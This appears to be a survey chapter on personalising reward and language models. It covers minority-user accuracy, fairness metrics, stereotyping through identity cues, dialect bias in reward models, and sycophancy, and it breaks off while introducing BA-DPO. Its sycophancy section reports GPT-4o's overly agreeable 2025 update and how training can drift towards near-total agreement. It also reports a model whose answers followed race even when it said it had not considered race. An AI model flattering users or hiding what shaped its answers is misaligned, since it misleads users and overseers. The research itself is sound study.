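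Dong and colleagues tested how eight methods perform for a minority user on P-SOUPS, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM. User 8, a simulated user in PersonalLLM, agrees with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. A model that predicted the majority vote perfectly would be wrong about this user on about two-thirds of pairs, which is worse than random guessing.

The model trained on majority votes failed to capture User 8's preferences. Training a separate reward model for each user preserved them. P-RLHF, which gives each user a vector in a shared model, preserved them only in part, although the study's summary table lists it as protecting minority users. The same table lists VPL and GPO as failing to protect them.

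Although separate models served User 8 best, P-RLHF had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets. It beat separate models, which came second, by up to 6% because it could use what it had learned from other users. Separate models also need far more data than a new user can provide. The PersonalLLM data came to about 42,000 samples per user, and separate models would be useless with only eight judgements.

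For new users, the researchers gave each method 30, 100 or 300 judgements. GPO did best and came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the majority model.

The only real people in the study were five Reddit TL;DR labellers, and none was a minority user. Each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Some of that agreement is automatic if each person's own vote counts towards the majority, since a member of a panel of five who picked at random would match the majority 69% of the time. Most methods performed about equally well on this dataset, so the evidence on minority users comes entirely from the simulations.

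Fitting a reward model to individual users can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model already trained for both, fitted it to individual users, and tested it again on RewardBench, a collection of text pairs in which one text is clearly better. Accuracy on the safety and reasoning pairs fell by up to 20% after training on PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, where users disagree a great deal, but stayed largely stable after training on Reddit TL;DR.

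Training on judgements about style may have weakened what the model had learned about safety, so this result doesn't mean that the users wanted unsafe text. The test measured how the reward model ranks texts, not what an assistant would write. The study's main base model was Llama 2, from 2023, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current models. The result is still a good reason to test safety again after personalisation, especially for users far from the majority.

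### How average accuracy hides the problem

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy depends on how common a user's preferences are. For each simulated user in PersonalLLM, they calculated a support rate, the average share of other users who would make the same choices. They counted the 15% of users with the lowest support rates as the minority. In DSP, they gave each simulated user one of five preferred styles. Two styles had 60% and 25% of the users, and the three minority styles had 5% each.

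Accuracy rose with the support rate under P-RLHF, VPL and GPO, although all three are meant to personalise. The table also includes two common remedies, reweighting and regularisation, each added to P-RLHF. Reweighting counts minority users' judgements more heavily in training, and regularisation penalises differences between users. PAFO is the researchers' own method.

| Method | PersonalLLM, everyone | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
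|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 83.2% | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 81.3% | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 80.6% | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 86.5% | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with regularisation | 87.3% | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 87.6% | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 88.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

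GPO adapted best to new users in the study by Dong and colleagues, but here it is the least accurate method for PersonalLLM's minority users. The results are compatible because the first is an average over users, most of whom are close to the majority. A method can become very good at recognising common tastes from a few judgements while mistaking rare tastes for common ones. GPO's 34% accuracy for minority users fits this explanation, since a method that had learned nothing about them would score about 50%.

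Overall accuracy hides most of this. Because 85% of users are in the majority, a 1-point gain for them cancels out a 5.7-point loss for the minority. GPO is 1 point more accurate than the pooled model for the majority and 23 points less accurate for the minority, yet its overall accuracy is only 2.6 points lower.

Researchers therefore also report measures based on each user's accuracy:

- **Worst-user accuracy** is the accuracy for the worst-served user, or for the worst-served tenth. It is easy to understand but unreliable when each user has few test judgements, as with the 38% that Meta Reward Modeling scored for its worst-served tenth.
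- **The Gini coefficient**, which economists use for income inequality, averages the differences between all pairs of users. It is 0 when the system serves everyone equally well.
- **The slope** is how much accuracy rises with the support rate. It is 0 when having rare tastes makes no difference.

With $N$ users, accuracies $a_u$ and mean accuracy $\bar a$, the Gini coefficient is

$$G=\frac{\sum_u\sum_v |a_u-a_v|}{2N^2\,\bar a}$$

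If a system is right 90% of the time for three managers and 50% of the time for a fourth, $G$ is 0.09. Zhao and colleagues report a $G$ of 0.143 for GPO, 0.102 for the pooled model and 0.070 for PAFO on PersonalLLM. Much of PAFO's figure is due to chance, because each user had only 20 test judgements. A system equally accurate for everyone, at PAFO's average accuracy, would still score about 0.045.

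The slope measures more directly whether accuracy is lower for people with rare tastes. It was 0.77 for the pooled model and 0.42 for PAFO. If one user's choices have 90% support and another's have 50%, these slopes imply accuracy gaps of 31 and 17 points. On average, random errors in users' accuracies raise the Gini coefficient but not the slope. But both measures can improve because accuracy has fallen for the people the system served best, so they need to appear alongside the accuracies.

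### Training a specialist for each group

PAFO aims for a Pareto improvement, which is a change that helps at least one group and harms none. MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, puts the worst-off group first even if others lose. Zhao and colleagues train their model in three stages:

1. They train a P-RLHF reward model on everyone's judgements, with some of each user's past choices in the prompt. The majority dominates the data, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
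2. They copy it and continue training on a minority group alone, which produces that group's specialist.
3. They start a final model from a minority specialist and train it on everyone's judgements. For each judgement, it learns to match the probability that the specialist for that user's group gives.

The third stage is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. Suppose the system compares a brisk draft with a gentle one for two managers. The majority's specialist might estimate an 80% chance that the first manager chooses the brisk draft, while the minority's specialist estimates a 25% chance that the second manager does. The final model learns to reproduce each estimate from that manager's vector and past choices. It also trains on the actual choices with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so that it doesn't just copy the specialists' mistakes. Developers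 need group labels during training but not afterwards.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage model only | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| All users learn from the first-stage model | 71.3% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
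| More ordinary training instead of distillation | 73.7% | 89.5% | 67.4% | 77.8% |
| Full method | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On PersonalLLM, the minority specialist gained 16 points of accuracy for the minority and lost 15 for the majority. A model of the same size reached 87% on minority users once it concentrated on them, so they weren't inherently hard to predict. The first-stage model was getting them wrong because it had learned mostly from other people.

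The full method raised minority accuracy by 4.7 points on PersonalLLM and 4.8 on DSP, only about 29% and 37% of the specialists' gains, without lowering majority accuracy. It also improved accuracy for both groups when the researchers set the size of PersonalLLM's minority at 10% or 20% instead of 15%.

PAFO's advantage over reweighting is less certain. PersonalLLM had 100 simulated users, so its minority was only 15 users, with 300 test judgements in total. PAFO got 225 right and reweighting got 220. The DSP results are more reliable because they come from 500 users. In that test, the majority lost 2 points under reweighting and none under PAFO. But Zhao and colleagues tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for minority judgements. A weight of 1.3 raises a 15% minority's share of the total weight to only 19%. Giving both groups equal influence would take a weight of 5.7. The study also didn't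 compare PAFO with MaxMin-RLHF or the group-robust method of Ramesh and colleagues.

Most of the 100 simulated PersonalLLM users probably had nearly the same preferences as one of the ten reward models, which makes it easier to train a specialist for a group. The concentration parameter determines how evenly each user's weights spread over the ten models. Zollo and colleagues warn that if this parameter is too low, users cluster tightly around the original models. They used values between 0.01 and 0.1 in their analysis, while Zhao and colleagues used 0.001.

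In its tests, PAFO learned a vector for each user from 20 judgements, then predicted 20 more by the same person. A property manager who has just made her first eight choices has no such vector, so the system would have to rely on the choices in its prompt. Including past choices in the prompt did help in the experiments, and the first choice helped more than the second. But the published results don't show how well PAFO works for new users with uncommon preferences.

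### Comparing texts with a group's own history

Rare preferences can also lose out when developers train the language model itself. A widely used form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several texts for the same prompt and score each one. It then makes texts with above-average scores more probable, and the rest less so. How strongly it pushes depends on the advantage,

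$$A=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R$ is the text's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that batch. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead use the mean and standard deviation of all the scores so far for users with similar preferences. They call the method P-GRPO.

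Suppose emails for managers who like a gentle tone have scored 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model now writes a batch that averages 0.4. In standard GRPO, an email that scores 0.4 has an advantage of 0 because it matches the batch average, so the model learns nothing from it. In P-GRPO, its advantage is 0.5 because it is half a standard deviation above the past average for these managers. P-GRPO therefore rewards progress for a group that the model has served badly, even when all the texts in a batch are about equally good.

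Wang and colleagues explain the benefit differently, with an example in which each text passes or fails. They calculate that under standard GRPO, a group whose texts pass half the time produces an average push of 1.0, while groups with pass rates of 10% and 90% each produce only 0.6. They conclude that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance. But putting each group's own mean and standard deviation into the P-GRPO formula gives the same three numbers. The example shows that very high and very low pass rates weaken training, but not that P-GRPO corrects this.

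The main test used real people's film histories from MovieLens, a dataset with about 6,000 users. The researchers sorted the users into ten groups by age, gender and occupation, and trained models to pick the film each person watched next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with a separate average for each group in the batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
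| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

VPL and P-GRPO have almost the same average accuracy, but the gap between groups is twice as large with VPL. Compared with ordinary GRPO, VPL raised the average by 3.4 points and nearly doubled the gap, while P-GRPO raised the average by 3.8 points and narrowed the gap slightly. In another comparison in the same paper, P-GRPO's advantage over GRPO was 2 points, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

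P-GRPO needs good grouping to keep the gap small. When the researchers replaced 75% of the group labels with random ones, its accuracy was still 73.9%, higher than GRPO's, but the gap grew to 18.7 points. With 50 groups instead of ten, the gap reached 26.9 points, probably because some groups had too little data. In both cases, how far the worst-served group had fallen behind was hard to see from average accuracy.

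P-GRPO hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The larger model stayed within 0.06 points of its original score, and the smaller one lost at most 0.6 points. The losses that Dong and colleagues found are therefore not inevitable, although MMLU doesn't test safety.

The MovieLens result is useful because it draws on real people's preferences, but those preferences are about films, not text. The groups are demographic, and people of the same age, gender and occupation can have very different tastes, so a smaller gap between groups doesn't show that P-GRPO helps someone whose preferences are unusual within their own group.

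### What happens with real people's judgements

*P-GenRM* includes one of the few tests that compare common and rare preferences among real people. It sorts judgements from 720 PRISM participants into groups with similar inferred preferences, each containing between 18 and 930 judgements. It then calculates accuracy both with every judgement counting equally and with every group counting equally.

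A pooled model predicted 63.4% of judgements correctly, but 60.6% when each group counted equally, so it did somewhat worse on the smaller groups. P-GenRM's figures were nearly identical, at 65.3% and 65.2%. These results support the idea that pooling favours common preferences and that personalisation can help. But the pooled model's 2.8-point difference is much smaller than the gaps among simulated users.

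P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% in its worst group to 75% in its best, but chance could explain the difference. The median group had 105 judgements, and at that size random variation alone would give a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The actual standard deviation was 4.0. The test could also miss errors about people with rare tastes, because P-GenRM formed the groups from its own descriptions of what people wanted. If it misclassified someone's rare taste as a common one, that person's judgements would end up in a large group.

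*PEBS* gives indirect evidence that personalisation matters most for unusual people. Adjusting for each person's use of the slider improved its predicted probabilities for PRISM participants' choices by 5.7% on average, measured by the Bradley-Terry loss. The median improvement was close to zero, and most of the gain came from a minority of participants whose baseline ratings were far from average. The evidence about taste is indirect because the adjustment concerns how harshly people rate, not which text they like better.

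Developers couldn't have identified these participants from their demographics. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was statistically reliably linked to people's baseline ratings, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. A system can therefore serve men and women, or young and old, equally well on average and still fail people with rare preferences in every group.

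Personalisation can still help some demographic groups more than others. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) tested several ways to match a model's toxicity to what individual PRISM participants would tolerate. Most methods helped most racial groups, but no method was best for all of them. One worked well for White and Mixed participants, and another for Asian and Hispanic or Latino participants. A third made the match worse for Mixed participants. The researchers advise caution because the groups differ in size and the study used an automatic toxicity score in place of people's own views.

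The largest experiment with real people, PRISM-X, suggests that personalisation adds little on average. Kirk and colleagues had participants compare four models without telling them which was which. One was a P-RLHF model fitted to each participant's earlier judgements, and another was trained on everyone's pooled judgements. After seeing one reply from each model, participants chose the personalised model's reply 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised model 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

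An average gain of 1.5 points could mean that everyone gains slightly, or that one person in ten gains 15 points and the rest gain nothing. The results in *PEBS* make the second pattern plausible, but the main comparisons in PRISM-X are averages over participants. Breaking them down by how often each person had agreed with others in the original PRISM data would help to show which pattern is correct.

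Even then, researchers would have to separate rare tastes from careless answers. Simulated minority users are perfectly consistent, which is why a specialist model could learn so much about them. A real person who clicks at random also agrees with others less often than most people do, so they would get a low support rate without having any unusual preferences to learn. Researchers could use repeat judgements to distinguish the two, but those who built these datasets didn't set out to collect them.

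## How personalised text can repeat stereotypes and a user's prejudices

A system that predicts the property manager's choices perfectly will copy any prejudice in them. Even if she has no prejudice, the system may guess her age or background and write for a typical person of that age or background. Bias can enter personalised text in four ways, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

| Route | Example | What suffers |
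|---|---|---|
| The user's choices disfavour a group | She picks curt drafts for Mr Hussain, and later drafts to him are curt | Fair content |
| The model guesses who the user is | She picks plain wording, and the model assumes that she has little education | Fair content and equal service |
| The scoring tool is biased | She writes in a dialect that the reward model handles badly | Equal service |
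| The model learns to agree with the user | She blames a tenant for damp, and the model stops mentioning the broken fan | The range of views she sees |

### Changing only the identity cue

Personalised systems are supposed to write differently for different people, so a difference between two users' texts doesn't prove stereotyping. A wanted adaptation follows from something the user has asked for or chosen. A stereotype follows from the group to which the model assigns the user. Developers can separate the two with a changed-cue test:

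1. Fix the request and the user's stated preferences, such as the manager's eight choices.
2. Change one identity cue, such as the name on her account.
3. Generate many texts for each version, because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.
4. Compare the two sets on a feature that matters, such as friendliness or accuracy.

If $m$ measures the feature, $x$ is the request, $p$ the stated preferences, and $a$ and $b$ the two cues, the test estimates

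$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[m(y)\mid x,p,a]-\mathbb{E}[m(y)\mid x,p,b]$$

To look for the manager's own prejudice, a developer would change the tenant's name instead of hers.

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven chatbots, all now old. They created about 120,000 requests for advice on universities or neighbourhoods. Some requests contained no clue to the user's race, some included a hint, such as dialect or an activity associated with a racial group, and some stated it. They then compared the recommended places with US government data on who lives or studies there.

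When users stated their race, the recommendations shifted strongly towards places with more people of that race. Someone who adds "keep in mind, I am Black" may want this. But the recommendations also shifted when users only mentioned an activity associated with a race. Dialect alone made little difference.

Asking the chatbot whether it had considered a user's race didn't reliably reveal whether race had influenced its answer. Without clues to the user's race, the neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended were 12.5% Black on average. For Black users, the average was 17.1% when the model later answered that it hadn't considered race, and 36.5% when it answered that it had. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of programming help, found that references to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in models' final responses than in their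 reasoning. A developer who searches only the final responses for mentions of identity can therefore miss its influence.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a large OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different names. The researchers used a language model to look for stereotypes in the differences. They found no difference in overall quality by the gender or race that a name suggests. Fewer than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype, and requests for stories produced the most. A name is a weak cue, and later studies have used stored profiles and whole conversations.

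The cue used to signal a user's identity affects how much bias a test finds. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared explicit statements of race with subtler cues, such as past conversations, in requests for health, legal and salary advice. Where the model's guess about the user's race clearly affected the advice, it had a larger effect than the race the researchers had tried to signal. If a model doesn't detect a cue, changing that cue won't show how the model treats people whose identity it does detect.

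A system can also pass the test without serving users equally. Kantharuban and colleagues found that the recommendations for users who revealed nothing were close to those for White users. A system that ignored race would pass, but users who aren't White would still have to explain more about themselves to get recommendations that suited them.

Not every difference that the test finds needs correcting. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered one politically charged question differently for a small group of users, all of whom were under 21. Adapting an answer for a child may be desirable. People have to decide whether age should affect the answer, even when the test can establish that it did.

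### Prejudice in the user's own choices

Suppose the manager's assistant keeps one score for friendliness towards tenants with English names and another for tenants with Muslim names. Both start at zero. She picks a friendly draft for Mr Clarke and curt ones for Mr Hussain and Mrs Begum. With the update rule from Meta Reward Modeling and a step size of 0.2, the first score rises to 0.1 and the second falls to −0.2.

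These scores differ only slightly between the two tenants. They give a friendly draft a 52% chance of being preferred to a curt one for Mr Clarke, and a 45% chance for Mr Hussain. But if the developer trains the language model towards these scores with $\beta=0.1$, it writes the friendly draft 73% of the time to Mr Clarke and 12% of the time to Mr Hussain. Three choices that the user may have made in a hurry then lead her to treat her tenants very differently.

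Real systems vary in how easily they could learn such a pattern. If a system puts her choices in the prompt, the model can use the tenants' names directly. A model with shared features can learn the pattern only if earlier annotators differed in how they treated such names. Otherwise, it might treat her choices as a general preference for curt email and write curtly to everybody, which would fit her choices less well but be fairer to Mr Hussain.

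The clearest experiment on how personalised text can repeat a user's prejudices is still Ferrara and colleagues' study with signed answers. But their simulated annotators shared a bias, so it doesn't show how well a system would pick up one real person's prejudice from a few judgements.

Personalised safety settings could carry a prejudice too. *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026) used PRISM participants' ratings to estimate how sensitive each person was to six kinds of toxicity, including attacks on identity groups. In two of the four versions tested, a person less sensitive than 90% of participants gets a target at the 90th percentile of toxicity. One of the two gives that target little weight, which limits the harm. In principle, both still set a higher target for attacks on identity groups when a person objects to them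 less.

The system chose from eight replies by an ordinary language model, and in all four versions its choices were on average less toxic than the replies participants had preferred. Slanina also found that the sensitivity estimates depended mostly on how much toxic text a person had happened to see, and only slightly on how they reacted to it. Someone shown very little abuse could therefore get a setting that suggests they tolerate it.

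### Stereotypes in invented users

Even a user with no prejudices can get stereotyped text when a model fills the gaps that a few choices leave. FSPO learned to fill them by training on invented users. Singh and colleagues built its 1,500 users for general questions as follows:

1. They combined ages, places and genders, and generated 30 short descriptions of people for each combination.
2. GPT-4o wrote questions that anyone might ask, and others tied to a trait, such as retirement for older people or breast cancer screening for women.
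3. A language model listed several viewpoints on each question and wrote an answer from each.
4. A language model read each invented user's description and decided which answer that user would prefer.

Their example is the question of how to learn to cook a delicious meal. They suggest that an online video better suits someone younger and good with technology, while a recipe book or cooking class may suit older people, or those with the time or money for a class. No cooks were asked what they prefer, so the data reflect language models' generalisations about young and old people, and training treats those generalisations as users' actual preferences.

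A made-up calculation shows what a model could learn from such data. Suppose 60% of younger cooks and 40% of older ones really prefer videos, and the same percentages prefer an adventurous holiday to a quiet one. Suppose also that age is the only link between the two tastes, and that there are equal numbers of younger and older people. Someone who picks the video then has a 52% chance of preferring the adventurous holiday:

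$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

If the invented data exaggerate the age difference to 95% against 5%, the chance becomes

$$0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$$

A model trained on the exaggerated data will predict someone's taste in holidays with about 90% confidence from one choice about cooking. Even if nobody mentions age, a 70-year-old who likes cooking videos will get holiday suggestions typical for a young person, and one who likes recipe books will get answers typical for an old person on many other questions. The changed-cue test could miss this problem entirely, because the model bases its prediction on the stated preference. To detect it, a developer would have to change only the cooking choice and see whether the holiday advice changes.

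One step in the design works against stereotyping. If a description didn't make clear which answer a user would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a matching detail to the description. Some invented users therefore have tastes, in food for example, that don't follow from their age, place or gender. But this happens only when the labelling model classes the description as too thin to predict the user's choice, and a strong stereotype makes it less likely to do so.

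Singh and colleagues didn't measure how strongly their users' preferences follow these three traits, so the size of the problem is unknown. For the first version of their human study, they recruited people evenly across genders and continents but reported only overall results. Breaking these down by age would help, as would comparing the invented users with survey answers from real people.

### What profiles and memories add

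In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used real survey answers to test what models do with demographic information. They asked seven models to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey as each of 1,000 respondents would. The models received either no information about the respondent, a profile with details such as age, education and region, or an invented conversation based on that profile.

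The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's answers for a person and that person's real answers. They also counted how often the model's answers were closer to the middle of a demographic group than the person's answers. If two members of the same group were chosen at random, the first would be closer to the middle than the second about 50% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Closer to the group's middle, profile | Closer to the group's middle, conversation |
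|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% |

Zhong and colleagues call this "alignment by stereotyping". Part of the effect is unavoidable. If a model has only a profile, its best guess for any person is close to the middle of that person's group, just as *PEBS* pulls uncertain estimates towards the population. The bigger problem with GPT-5.1 is that its accuracy improved so little. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate and still gave most people answers closer to the middle of their group.

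Conversations reduced the pull towards the group, but they weren't clearly better. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.54 with conversations about careers and 0.57 with conversations about investments, both lower than with no information. The conversations were invented from the same profiles, so they added little about a person's actual values.

A user's profile can also make a model worse at tasks where the profile should make no difference. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), earlier researchers found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users described as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether a user's stored profile affects how well a model understands other people's emotions.

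One of their questions is about Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion. Whoever asks, the correct answer is that he will most likely feel joy. The researchers removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background, which left 33. They took 30 profiles and wrote a privileged and a disadvantaged version of each that differed in money, family and connections.

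| Model | No profile | Privileged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for privileged users, one was significantly more accurate for disadvantaged users, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Each question is worth 3 percentage points, so the gap between users was less than one question for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two for DeepSeek-R1. Claude answered three to five fewer questions correctly with any profile than with none. A developer could avoid both the gap and this drop by leaving stored memories out of the prompt when they are irrelevant to the request.

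The results for particular groups were less consistent. DeepSeek-R1 did better with Christian users than with Muslim ones, while Qwen3 4B did much better with Muslim users. An audit of one model therefore reveals little about which groups another will serve badly.

### Guessing identity from conversation

A model can infer a user's background from their prompts and adjust its answers to match, even if the user hasn't filled in a profile. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes this as implicit personalisation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied it with 14,000 scripted conversations in which users mentioned food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a group.

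The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the user's apparent group from a model's internal activity. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe identified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations full of stereotypically Asian interests, and 7.4% of the time after neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When asked directly for the user's race, the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

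Even when users stated their gender, the probe found the wrong one in Llama up to 38.6% of the time if they then discussed interests associated with another gender. A man who designs clothes might therefore get advice written for a woman even after telling the model he is a man.

Real conversations contain fewer stereotypes than these scripts. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put real conversations from the PRISM dataset before questions about health, law, benefits, politics and pay. In some of these areas, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. Answers to political questions leaned conservative for older users and liberal for younger ones.

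Those results show how often answers differed, but not whether the differences were large enough to matter. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the test with three newer or smaller models and added a second collection of conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the recommended salaries for the two most different groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. In the other areas, answers differed on at most two questions in 50. With thousands of conversations, even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

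Individual conversations made a much bigger difference, changing salary recommendations by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation was usually the best predictor of the recommendation. People who had talked about luxury travel got higher recommendations, and people who had talked about budgets or looking for a job got lower ones. This can still disadvantage a group. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps to explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. A test that changed only the user's age would miss this, because the models respond to the topic. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

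Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, also did poorly at inferring people's traits from a single PRISM conversation, beating a constant guess of the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. Models can infer more from longer histories. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B read users' chat histories after researchers removed everything the users said explicitly about themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common group scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The model relied partly on clues left in the chats and partly on stereotypes.

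Eight choices between emails probably reveal little about who the manager is, but an assistant that remembers two years of her conversations could infer a great deal about her. The risk therefore grows as developers give assistants longer memories.

### Bias in the scoring tool

A reward model can disadvantage people before it has learned anything about them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English (which they call African American Language). They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and translated the prompts and replies into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. The models' average accuracy at picking the better reply fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

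Small changes in a prompt's grammar could reverse a reward model's judgement. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred a reply that gave out a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored replies in mainstream English higher than the same replies in the dialect, even when the user had written in the dialect. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no clear preference. Many of these texts were social media posts without a prompt, so neither test closely matches a conversation between a speaker of the dialect and a chatbot.

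Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found mixed preferences when ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in mainstream or African American English. On average, they scored mainstream English higher for problems about algorithms and African American English higher for logic and planning, but the differences were small. Dialect had a clearer effect on the language models' accuracy, which fell by 3.1 percentage points on problems in African American English, but by no more than 1.2 points when Yang translated the problems into other languages or added random typing errors.

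Together, the two studies are better evidence that speakers of African American English get poorer service than that the dialect is penalised in general. Personalisation could help if a user's choices correct the scores, but the problem remains if the starting model gives inaccurate scores to the texts the user chooses between.

Automatically replying in the user's dialect isn't a safe remedy either. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Switching to the dialect because a user writes in it may stereotype them. Letting users choose between replies in each style would be a better guide to which they prefer.

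Toxicity detectors can distort personal preferences in a similar way. Slanina notes that detectors trained on majority votes can misjudge minority dialects, and warns that this may pull users with uncommon profiles towards the average. Detectors can also penalise frank discussion. One PRISM participant asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women and women of colour, and preferred a reply saying that the arguments often rest on religious or moral beliefs rather than evidence. The detector scored this reply 0.28 out of 1 for identity attacks. One version of the personalised system chose a vaguer reply that scored 0.004.

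### Agreement that narrows what people see

People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their choices can teach a model to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

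That update went to everyone, so a model can agree too much without being personalised. But a personalised model has more information about what each user wants to hear. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make the problem worse in some cases.

Repeated training can turn a mild preference for agreement into near-total agreement. Suppose the manager picks the reply that agrees with her 60% of the time, and the model starts out neutral. With $\beta=1$, one round of training makes the model agree 60% of the time. If the developer uses each newly trained model as the reference for the next round, every round multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. After five rounds the model agrees 88% of the time, and after ten rounds 98%, although her preference hasn't changed. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, agreement stays at 60%.

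Singh and colleagues warn that personalisation can create echo chambers, and Slanina warns that it can entrench a user's standards by repeatedly serving text that matches them. There is some evidence that different people already get different facts. In *ConsistencyAI*, Qwen3-Max gave two main kinds of answer when asked whether the border between the United States and Mexico is secure. Users whose answers began with facts about enforcement had an average age of 39, while those whose answers began with geography had an average age of 21. Both kinds of answer can be accurate, but people who see only one kind may form different impressions of the border.

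These studies compare individual answers, so they can't show whether anyone's views narrow over months of use. They also don't show that agreeing with a user is wrong in itself. If the manager likes short emails, the assistant should write them. If she thinks a tenant caused the damp, it can keep her preferred tone but should still tell her about the broken fan. To check whether an assistant does this, developers can reverse the changed-cue test by keeping the user and the question the same, changing only the user's stated opinion, and seeing whether any relevant facts disappear from the answer.

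## Whether a bias can be removed while a preference is kept

A changed-cue test can reveal that the property manager's assistant writes more curtly to Mr Hussain than to Mr Clarke. Correcting this is harder, because the assistant learned both the bias and her taste for short, unapologetic email from the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues designed a training method, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), to separate the bias from the preference. Developers first specify a declared attribute, which is a feature of the text that should not sway the model, such as a woman's name in the signature. The method then estimates how strongly each annotator favours that attribute and keeps that part of their judgements out of the trained model.

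### A separate term for each annotator's bias

Let $\delta(x,y)$ be 1 if text $y$ has the declared attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\theta_k$ be annotator $k$'s bias towards it. BA-DPO assumes that this annotator judges each text by the score

$$r(x,y)+\theta_k\,\delta(x,y)$$

instead of by its true score, $r(x,y)$. An annotator with $\theta_k=1$, for example, adds a point to any answer signed Emily but none to the same answer signed Greg.

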